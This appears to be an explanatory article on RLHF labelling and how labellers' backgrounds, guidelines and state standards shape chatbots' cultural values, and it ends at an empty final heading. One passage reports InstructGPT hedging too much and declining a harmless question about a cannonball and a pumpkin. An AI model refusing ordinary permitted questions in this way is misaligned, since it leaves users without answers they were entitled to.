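# Human feedback labelling and chatbots' sensitivity to cultural values

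## What is human feedback labelling, and what counts as a cultural value?

In human feedback labelling, people called labellers compare, rate or write a chatbot's answers, and developers train the chatbot on the results. Developers turned to this method because a good answer is often easier to recognise than to define. Much of what labellers judge has no correct answer, such as how blunt a reply may be, whether a joke is offensive, or whether a grown child should put a parent's wishes before a career. People in different parts of the world tend to settle these questions differently, so labellers' choices can teach the chatbot their values as well as their judgements of quality, and it takes some care to tell the two apart.

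### One prompt through the pipeline

A chatbot begins as a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next word across a large body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then rambles on about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A comparable model with further training writes two sentences and stops.

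*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method for that further training, using InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Suppose a user writes: "I have a job offer abroad, but my parents want me to stay and look after them. What should I do?"

Labellers first write example answers to prompts, using the labelling guidelines (the developer's written instructions on what counts as a good answer). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate these answers word by word. InstructGPT's SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts.

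Next, the model writes several candidate answers. Answer A might tell the user that their life is their own and suggest arranging care from a distance, while answer B might treat the parents' wish as a real obligation and suggest asking the employer for time to talk it over with the family. Suppose the labeller picks B. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together make a preference pair. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

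The pairs train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced so that it produces a single number, r, for any prompt and answer. The link between those numbers and the labellers' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(A)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If B scores one point more than A, the formula gives B a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A gap of two points gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If two labellers choose opposite answers to the same prompt, their choices push the gap in opposite directions. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had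 trained on only about 72% of the time.

Preference optimisation comes last. The chatbot writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This whole route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its objective in the standard form:

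maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the chatbot in training and π_ref the model it started from, normally the SFT model. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, in which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the chatbot's probabilities over possible answers have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the chatbot tends to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates, or to give only a few stock replies.

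The penalty matters a good deal for values because the same labels can change a chatbot's advice almost completely or hardly at all, depending on the penalty's strength, β. Rafailov and colleagues derive the ideal solution to the objective, in which an answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 99% of the time and answer B 1% of the time, and the reward model scores B one point higher. With β at 1, B rises to only about 3%. With β at 0.25 it reaches 36%, and with β at 0.1 it passes 99%.

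Two other methods of preference optimisation come up often. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on stored preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of each chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, still uses reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of new answers to each prompt, and training raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to how its score compares with the rest of the group.

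Today's training recipes are longer than InstructGPT's. Lambert describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 on about a million SFT examples, most of them written by other models, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some newer recipes train a set of specialist models, then merge their skills. Preference training still does the most to set a model's style and the preferences that are hard to write down.

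### What researchers measure as cultural values

The word "value" has two unrelated meanings in this field. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that a value in reinforcement learning is a numerical estimate of future reward, while a human value is usually a moral or ethical principle. A reward model's score predicts people's choices, and researchers need separate measurements to determine whether it reflects anyone's principles.

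Researchers mostly borrow their measures of cultural values from social science. The World Values Survey has polled national samples in almost 100 countries about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed ten of its indicators into two axes, known as the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators.

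| Answers towards the traditional pole | Answers towards the survival pole |
|---|---|
| God is very important in my life | Security matters more than self-expression |
| Children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence | I am not very happy |
| Abortion is never justifiable | Homosexuality is never justifiable |
| I am very proud of my nationality | I would not sign a petition |
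| Greater respect for authority would be good | One needs to be careful in trusting people |

The opposite answers count towards the secular-rational and self-expression poles. To place a country on the map, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) puts every item on a common scale, reverses items where needed so that higher numbers point the same way, and averages over respondents using the survey's weights. A language model's answers to the same questions can be scored in the same way. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the model less directly, by presenting it with scenarios built around the survey items and converting the probability of each answer back to the survey's scale.

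The two axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on the ten indicators, which is why the map is so popular. However, it plots national averages, and people within a country vary widely around them. Sources also disagree somewhat on how to read the map. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats it as a set of relations between societies, not a ranking, while the World Values Survey's own page on the 2023 edition describes the general drift towards secular and self-expressive values as "emancipatory moral progression". This matters to anyone who uses the map to judge a chatbot, because the map's makers do not regard all directions on it as equal.

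Other studies skip the axes and compare stances on particular moral and political questions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) does this for reward models, using 493 questions from American opinion polls. Elle uses the reward model to score every possible answer to a question, converts the scores into percentages, and measures the distance between those percentages and a given group's answers. The result runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. This gives more detail than two coordinates, but it depends heavily on which questions the pollsters chose.

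Knowing a culture's customs is different from understanding its values. A reader can check an answer about how Holi is celebrated, but not one about whether a daughter ought to give up a job abroad for her parents. A model could describe every festival in India correctly and still give advice that few Indian families would find sensible.

Survey answers are also an imperfect guide to conduct. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in a standard questionnaire on abstract values and then rank the values that mattered to them in concrete situations. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that weakness may come from the method, since participants mostly picked their values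 from a list made for each question, and a language model then matched those values to the questionnaire's categories. But priorities also shifted with the topic. Participants ranked conformity above self-direction on questions of law and social justice, but ranked self-direction well above conformity on personal life choices. The job offer abroad involves both family duty and personal choice, so a national average is a poor guide to what any one person would want to hear about it.

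Preference pairs also record which answer a person chose but not why. Yao and colleagues looked at PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated chatbots' answers and explained their ratings, and kept only the conversations about values or controversial subjects. Even there, 11.4% of the explanations cited agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% cited helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. The share citing values did not rise steadily with the value gap, which is how much the chosen and rejected answers differ in the values they express. It was 5.7% in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap, 15.5% in the next quarter, and 10.4% in the quarter with the largest. The 11.4% is probably an underestimate of the influence of values, since a person may call an answer helpful because it fits their outlook. Still, a preference label is not always evidence of a person's values.

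### Offence, politeness and emotional tone

The InstructGPT labellers rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7. They also marked whether it denigrated a protected group, contained sexual or violent content, expressed a moral judgement, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Ouyang and colleagues had at first asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labellers had to guess too much about how people would use the text.

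Emotional awareness also counts as a cultural value. Lambert gives two replies to a user panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The warm one acknowledges the stress first, then suggests a single practice run and a rest. The practical advice is nearly identical, so a labeller who prefers one reply is judging its manner. A reply that seems kind in one place can seem gushing or intrusive in another, and a direct refusal can likewise seem honest or rude.

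These reactions may not match the values people report in surveys, so researchers have to test whether the two are related. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) assigns labellers to zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map by country of birth, then examines how the zones relate to the labellers' ratings. Labellers rate how harmful an item is to them personally, so a toxicity label from such a study reflects both the item and the person who rated it.

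### Knowing a culture, adapting to a user, holding a value

People who ask for a "culturally sensitive" chatbot may want it to know about a culture, to adapt to users from that culture, or to express the culture's values in its default answers.

Knowledge is the easiest of these to test, but it does not guarantee the others. *The Culture Within* (2026) cites earlier work in which models recognised cultural information but failed to apply it. The study looks for cultural information inside a model, then intervenes on it to test whether it affects the model's decisions.

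Adapting to a culture takes more than knowing about it. In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) break adaptation into steps. The model has to detect that a request depends on culture, work out which culture from cues such as the language, a place name or the word "flat" for an apartment, and fit the content, tone and register of its reply to that setting. They want the model to acknowledge the ambiguity when there are too few cues, rather than fall back on a Western default.

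Holding a value is different again. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), a study of English–Japanese translation, notes that a model might endorse steep hierarchies on a questionnaire and still write a blunt email to a superior. A model could also write a deferential email even though its general advice is individualist. It is also unclear what holding Korean values, for example, would involve. Yao and colleagues define the target as the whole spread of judgements within a community, not a single typical answer. They asked participants to respond once for themselves and once for what their community expects, and the two sets of answers were similar but not the same.

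In standard RLHF, the reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it affects which of these aims labels can serve. If the prompt about the job abroad contains no information about the user, labels from Seoul and Oslo can only shift the default advice that every user receives. For a chatbot to learn from labels how to adapt to different users, the prompts have to include information about the user, and the labellers have to judge the answers with that user in mind.

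## Who does the labelling, and whose instructions do they follow?

Most labellers are paid to judge answers and follow instructions that somebody else wrote. Two groups are well documented because in 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each described the people who labelled answers for an early chatbot.

### Two early workforces

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice when a text might upset a particular group, so they tested applicants on flagging sensitive passages, ranking answers and writing replies to delicate prompts. They looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 when they graded the written replies. OpenAI could not legally choose contractors by their demographics, so the researchers also asked applicants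 which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

Only 19 of OpenAI's labellers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with one person from each of seven other countries. The dataset they worked on was more than 96% English. Any two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, while choosing between two answers at random would give 50% agreement. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person label each comparison, so the training data doesn't show most of the disagreement.

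Anthropic made different choices, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It recruited Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and added more people from Upwork. Labellers chatted with a model and picked the better of two answers at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Early on, about 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read those people's conversations and kept the ones who wrote well and raised interesting subjects, because they expected them to be good judges too. Anthropic also tried an international pool of workers, but its researchers thought the quality was considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

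| | InstructGPT labellers | Anthropic's regular labellers | Anthropic's occasional labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Largest ethnic group | Southeast Asian, 53% | White, 68% | White, 82% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

So two companies using broadly the same method in the same year collected feedback from very different people. Neither group resembled the public that would use the chatbots, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own labellers. Collections such as PRISM, which set out to gather feedback from many countries, are an exception.

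### A larger and less visible industry

Labelling has since become a big business. Surge AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2020, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and about 110 employees in 2025. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Contractors do the labelling, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge had signed up more than a million of them. A pool of that size could be far more varied than OpenAI's 40 contractors, but knowing its size is not enough to tell who judged a particular model's answers.

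Labelling work has also moved towards specialists. Surge now emphasises fields such as medicine, law and the academic disciplines, where an ordinary labeller often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. This probably improves the accuracy of the labels. Its effect on cultural values is harder to guess, since doctors recruited for their medical knowledge also bring their professional habits, including how doctors in their country deliver bad news.

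Pay and employment status are in dispute. Anthropic tried to pay its 2022 labellers well above California's minimum wage, and 17 of the 19 people in OpenAI's survey thought their pay was fair. But in May 2025, a proposed class action in California accused Surge of misclassifying labellers as independent contractors instead of employees. No ruling or settlement had become public by November 2026. Payment methods can also affect the data. Anthropic's labellers on Mechanical Turk were paid by the task, which encouraged quick conversations. They supplied 80–85% of the regular group's comparisons, although about as many labellers worked through Upwork.

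Some labellers are chatbot users rather than contractors. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presume that OpenAI trains later reward models on these choices. Developers also use language models as labellers, and Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, cite an estimate that this costs a tenth as much as human labelling.

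Lodoen and Orchard argue that chatbot users cannot know who the labellers were or what outlook they brought, and that the text therefore seems neutral, as if it had no author. Even the 2022 papers, which are fairly open, describe their labellers through small anonymous surveys that nobody can use to check whether, say, the Bangladeshi labellers preferred different answers from the American ones.

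### How guidelines and checks narrow the choices

Developers influence the labels before anyone compares two answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the labellers', because the researchers wrote the guidelines and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. For the final evaluations, they told labellers to favour answers that showed kindness and did not assume "football" meant the American game. In borderline cases, they asked labellers to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. This rule is sensible, but it favours a particular standard of manners, and expectations of customer service vary a good deal from country to country.

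OpenAI told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the researchers suspect that this instruction is partly why the finished model hedged too much. It even declined to predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin. Labellers who preferred blunt answers would still have had to follow the instruction.

Anthropic gave labellers more freedom, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues hoped that a varied crowd would make up for the lack of close checking. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that this avoids the developer's responsibility to define acceptable behaviour and risks inconsistency. This is a fair objection, although Anthropic did give labellers some guidance. Most of it concerned helpfulness and honesty, with repeated warnings not to reward invented facts, websites or statistics. A smaller part dealt with emotional tone.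 The company told labellers that someone describing a difficult personal situation might need empathy, that someone with a practical request would want a concise reply, and that the chatbot should always be polite and friendly.

Screening applicants for agreement with staff can narrow the range of labellers further. Suppose a test contains 60 comparisons about plain quality and 40 about tact or offence, and the pass mark is 75. An applicant who agrees with the staff on 80% of each kind scores 80 and passes. Another who agrees on 80% of the quality comparisons but only half of those about tact or offence scores 68 and fails. The second applicant judges quality just as well as the first, but fails because they have different ideas about what is tactful or offensive.

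Quality checks can continue this pressure after hiring. Bai and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which researchers label a small set of examples, mix them into everyone's work and treat their own answers as correct. This gives labellers a reason to move towards the researchers' choices, and newcomers a reason to move towards those of experienced colleagues. Anthropic found that this arrangement did not suit open-ended conversations. When it had labellers review each other's work, those who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores. A company that dismissed people for low agreement would lose some of the labellers willing to discuss contentious subjects.

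It's less clear how much narrowing took place in practice. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without a screening test, and its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened group. Reward models trained on some of the screened labellers predicted the others' choices with about 70% accuracy, compared with 72% for the labellers they had trained on. Anthropic didn't screen its labellers for agreement, and they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. The tasks differed too much for a fair comparison between the companies, but the OpenAI figures suggest that the choice of suppliers may have mattered more than the test.

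### How much latitude labellers keep

No set of guidelines settles every case. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the remaining freedom "alignment discretion" and compare it to a judge's discretion. In the earlier example of the job offer abroad, a principle of personal freedom favours the answer that tells the user their life is their own, while a principle of respect for non-Western views might favour the answer that takes the parents' wish seriously. A labeller who picks either one has ranked the two principles, but the label doesn't record that ranking. Judges usually give reasons and higher courts can correct them, but a labeller's choice has no such review, and training can spread its effects across millions of conversations.

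To measure this discretion, Buyl and colleagues used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar dataset from Peking University. They took 21 principles from a project on public input into a chatbot's written constitution. For each principle, OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which answer in a pair followed it better, or that neither did. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either GPT-4o chose the same answer under every principle for which it made a choice, or it chose neither answer under any principle.

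When the principles do agree, a labeller who follows them has no choice to make. The study's measure of arbitrariness is how often labellers choose the other answer anyway:

arbitrariness = P(label opposes the principles | the principles agree)

This came to 28.9% for Anthropic's data and 14.4% for the general preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF. Where principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often the label matched each one, then used a Bradley–Terry-type formula to turn the counts into a weight for every principle. The greater a principle's weight, the more likely the label was to match it in a conflict.

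The labellers in Anthropic's data gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, which is unsurprising in a dataset about harm. When principles conflicted, the labellers sometimes decided against even the highest-ranked ones.

"Arbitrary" is probably too strong for the 28.9%. Anthropic's labellers were not working from these 21 principles, and GPT-4o's reading of a principle is a judgement too, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. Other models of the time also departed from GPT-4o's verdicts on Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%, while GPT-4o opposed its own verdicts less than 1% of the time. Some of the labellers' apparent arbitrariness is therefore probably ordinary disagreement with one model.

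Buyl and colleagues found that the labellers' priorities mostly carried over to the reward models but not to the chatbots trained with them. They ranked the principles by their weight for the labellers and for each model, then counted the share of pairs of principles that appeared in opposite order. Two reward models that they trained on Anthropic's data reversed only 14% and 21% of the pairs, though one gave respect for non-Western views far less weight than the labellers had. Two chatbots that they trained with these reward models reversed 71% and 44%, slightly more than before the training. However, the researchers tested the chatbots by asking them to choose between two answers, and a chatbot may judge other people's text differently from how it writes its own.

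### Did "delve" come from African labellers?

A popular theory is that ChatGPT often uses the word "delve" because of its labellers. OpenAI is said to have outsourced labelling to African countries where the word is supposedly more common in formal English, and the labellers to have rewarded answers that sounded right to them. If so, a regional habit of speech spread to users worldwide who never knew about the labellers.

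The theory combines the claim that human feedback made "delve" more common with the claim that it did so because of the labellers' variety of English. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) offers some support for the first claim. It considers several explanations for the words that ChatGPT overuses and treats RLHF as a plausible source, partly because of the way AI companies buy feedback from workers. However, the study's experiment suggested that people may react to "delve" differently from the other overused words, so an explanation that fits "delve" may not fit the rest, and vice versa.

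None of this establishes the second claim. Labellers anywhere might think "delve" sounds polished. Their influence also depends on the task, since labellers who write example answers can introduce their own vocabulary, while those who compare candidate answers can only favour words the model already produces. A good test would ask labellers from different countries to choose between answers that differ only in whether they use "delve". Only one of the 19 respondents to the InstructGPT survey came from an African country, Zimbabwe, which gives the theory little support, but the survey was small and covered people who had worked on ChatGPT's predecessor.

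### When a state writes the instructions

Governments can write labelling rules as well. China issued a national standard for labelling generative-AI data, GB/T 45674-2025, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The standard, *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), distinguishes labelling that teaches a model to do tasks from labelling that makes its answers safer. It covers the rules labellers follow, their safety training, how tasks are assigned and how finished work is checked. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft it, as did universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

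The clearest evidence of the values involved comes from the draft labelling specifications that China published in April 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them the following year. The introduction to CSET's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* explains that "safety" in the draft includes protecting people from physical harm and preventing disinformation, but also censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that shows China in an unflattering light. A companion draft on training data, which CSET also translated, lists violations of "socialist core values" as the first risk and discrimination as the second. When CSET published its translation of the labelling draft, it had not found a public full text of the final version, so the wording may have changed.

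Under rules like these, a labeller has to mark down an answer that criticises the Party, whatever they think of it. Hiring a more varied group of labellers would make little difference to such labels. A company's guidelines can also override personal opinion, but they apply only to that company's models, while a national standard can apply to every developer in the country.

It is unclear how strictly China applies the rules. GB/T 45674 is officially a recommended standard, but it has some practical weight because a companion standard on basic safety requirements refers developers to it for labelling. That companion standard supports the registration and testing of chatbots that could shape public opinion. The introduction to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* questions how far China can enforce the companion standard's stricter parts, given the fierce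 competition among its AI companies and how quickly they release new models.

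## Do people from different cultures judge the same answer differently?

People from different countries judge the same text differently, but the evidence so far suggests that judgements vary more within countries than between them. Nationality therefore affects labels where guidelines leave labellers some freedom, but less than many people expect.

### One comment, several verdicts

Much of the evidence concerns online comments rather than chatbot answers. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts that labellers in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States marked as hateful or not. They took 980 posts from an existing, largely American collection and 600 from Reddit and YouTube discussions in the other four countries. Every post had five labellers in each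 country, whose majority view set that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts.

One post about special treatment for Aboriginal Australians used a slur for them. Most of the labellers in Australia, Britain and South Africa called the post hateful, while most of those in the United States and Singapore did not. The Americans and Singaporeans may have been more tolerant of the post, or they may not have recognised the slur.

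For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated 40 of the 4,554 comments. One comment asked whether Americans' growing support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. A majority of raters found it offensive in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions, but not in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, Oceania or the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries).

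This split doesn't clearly follow the divide between religious and secular societies, and some of it may be chance. The researchers picked the comment out of thousands because regions disagreed about it so strongly, and the study guaranteed only three labellers per region for each comment, so one person could decide a region's result.

How much people disagree also depends on the comment. Davani and colleagues found that regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation. In CREHate, pairs of countries agreed on an average of 80.5% of the posts from the American collection, but only 76.2% of the posts from the other four countries.

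Chatbot conversations are closer to what labellers judge in training. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) collected safety ratings for 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. They recruited 93 labellers in India and 80 in the United States, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, compared with three to five in most datasets. These ratings could show whether Indians and Americans judge a chatbot differently, but the paper reports no comparison between the two countries. It concentrates on a second set of 350 conversations, which only Americans rated.

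In the American set, 104 labellers each rated all 350 conversations, not counting 19 people whom the researchers excluded for careless work. The majority's verdict differed from an in-house safety expert's in 34% of conversations, usually with the expert calling the conversation unsafe and the majority calling it safe. In CREHate, two countries' verdicts differed on about 21% of posts. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but hiring experts instead of members of the public may change safety labels at least as much as hiring in another country.

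### Variation between countries and within them

Two countries would disagree on some posts even if nationality had no effect, because any two small groups of people will sometimes reach different verdicts. To estimate how often this happens, Lee and colleagues randomly drew two groups of five labels for each post from the 25 available, ignoring nationality, and compared the majority verdicts. Over 100,000 repetitions, the mixed groups agreed on about 81% of posts, while pairs of countries agreed on an average of 78.8%.

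Two groups formed at random, regardless of nationality, disagree about 19% of the time, compared with about 21% when each group comes from a single country. The difference is small on average but varies a lot between pairs of countries. Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7% of posts, more than the random groups did, while Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0%, far less than chance would explain.

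The comparison has two weaknesses. The random groups contain people from several countries, so the 19% may include disagreement between countries as well as between individuals. A cleaner test would compare two groups from the same country, but that would need more than five labellers per country. The researchers also used different companies to recruit labellers in different countries: Prolific in Australia, Britain and South Africa, Mechanical Turk in the United States and Tictag in Singapore. Singapore's verdicts differed most from the others, and some of that difference may reflect the kind of person who works for Tictag.

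D3CODE allows a more direct comparison. Davani and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people in the same region, and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people in one region and people elsewhere. North Americans, for example, scored 0.14 with one another and 0.11 with outsiders, which means they disagreed roughly 86% and 89% as much as they would if they rated at random. The study deliberately chose contentious comments, which lowers agreement both within and between regions.

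People in six of the eight regions agreed significantly more with one another than with outsiders. People in the Sinosphere did not, and the result for the Indian region was not significant. *GRASP* (2023) likewise found no significant internal agreement in these two regions, although people over 50 in the Sinosphere did agree with one another. Age often mattered too, although age groups on their own showed no such pattern in judgements of chatbot safety.

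Davani and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about moral values, such as loyalty, purity and respect for authority, and sorted those with similar answers into six groups. Agreement reached 0.18 in one group, higher than in any region, but was only 0.07 in another. People who share moral values can therefore agree more than people who share a region, though they don't always.

Where the data allow a comparison, variation is larger within countries or regions than between them. Recruiting one labeller from each of 20 countries would therefore add 20 individual opinions, but would reveal little about what is typical of any of those countries.

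### How the choice of participants changes the best model

PRISM is the broadest of these collections to deal with chatbot answers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Their British and American samples roughly matched the census, and they balanced recruitment elsewhere as far as Prolific's pool of workers allowed. The full sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people. All participants had to speak English, and almost all the conversations are in English.

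Participants completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Kirk and colleagues then asked each of them to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The best-rated model then continued the conversation. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what counted as a good answer, because they wanted people's own opinions. Since every rating is linked to a participant's profile, researchers can see which people preferred which answers.

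Survey participants strongly agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. When asked whether it should reflect their own values, they averaged only 54, and opinions varied widely.

In the first of three case studies, Kirk and colleagues tested whether different people start different conversations. They sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and found some differences between groups. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, for instance, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. But only 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, and people of very different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People's ratings still differed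 when their questions were this similar.

The second case study ranked the models by how often participants preferred one to another. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than in the whole sample. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places in Africa. These shifts don't necessarily reflect regional values. The order of the top ten models changed a good deal between random samples of 100 people, so a regional ranking can move by chance. The rankings also depended on the topic. Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in open-ended ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Kirk and colleagues balanced the three types of conversation, but participants chose their own questions, so people in two regions could rank the models differently because they had asked about different things.

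In the third case study, the researchers let a small group pick its favourite model, then measured how well that model suited a wider population. They varied the group's size from 10 to 100 people and also tried groups made up only of men, only of white people or only of people aged 45 and over. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the public badly. In the American sample, a group of 100 men chose a worse model for the population on average than a representative group of 100 did. A group of 100 white people chose a better one on average than the representative group, but their choice left non-white people worse off.

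No choice of participants would have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when compared with three randomly chosen others, against 25% by chance. The models date from 2023 and the rankings are obsolete, but it is still a problem to choose one model for people who disagree.

### Following a norm or a personal preference

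Advice differs from offence because a person may know what their culture expects and still prefer to do something else. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, studied this conflict with 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In a typical scenario, a guest at a family dinner in Ukraine would rather leave some food on the plate, although politeness calls for finishing the meal. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The study collected 4,098 judgements of 63 scenarios.

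| Participants' country | Chose personal preference for themselves | Thought most people would find it appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| Britain | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |

Brazilians were more willing to break a norm than they thought others would accept, while South Africans were more cautious than they thought they needed to be. Participants in the United States chose personal preference much less often than Brazilians did, although the United States scores far higher on the standard index of individualism. This doesn't fit the common idea that people in individualist countries put their own wishes first. The percentages are fairly rough because there were, on average, 40 participants per country.

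The country where a scenario was set explained more of the variation in people's choices than the participant's own country did. This is probably partly because each country had its own situations and norms, some of which are easier to break than others. The participant's country still had a significant effect, but age and gender did not.

People agreed least when they judged scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see familiar norms as more negotiable and rely on a simpler picture of foreign ones. If so, asking outsiders to label answers on behalf of a culture would make that culture look more uniform than it is. The instructions also told participants which action followed the local expectation. This probably encouraged them to follow it, especially in countries they knew little about.

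A larger study found almost no national differences. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, had 550 people judge more than 2,200 everyday dilemmas, with ten people per dilemma. In one, a manager has to decide whether to admit their own fear of layoffs to a worried team. Each dilemma offers one action that shows a trait, such as empathy or assertiveness, and one that doesn't. The table shows how often each group chose the action showing the trait.

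| Trait | England | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| Emotion regulation | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 41% | 43% |

The largest gap between nationalities is four percentage points. The largest gap between age groups is six, with people under 35 choosing the empathetic action 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 41% of the time. These results are good evidence that the English and Americans weigh such dilemmas similarly on average, and a reason not to assume that every judgement about emotional tone depends on culture.

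The study provides much less evidence about the rest of the world, because only about 7% of the ratings came from people outside England and the United States, and it combined them into one group. Groups can also have the same average despite making opposite choices. If the English favoured empathy at work and Americans favoured it at home, both groups could still score 42% overall. A stronger test would compare groups on each dilemma separately, with many more than ten people judging each one.

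### When a difference is not a difference in values

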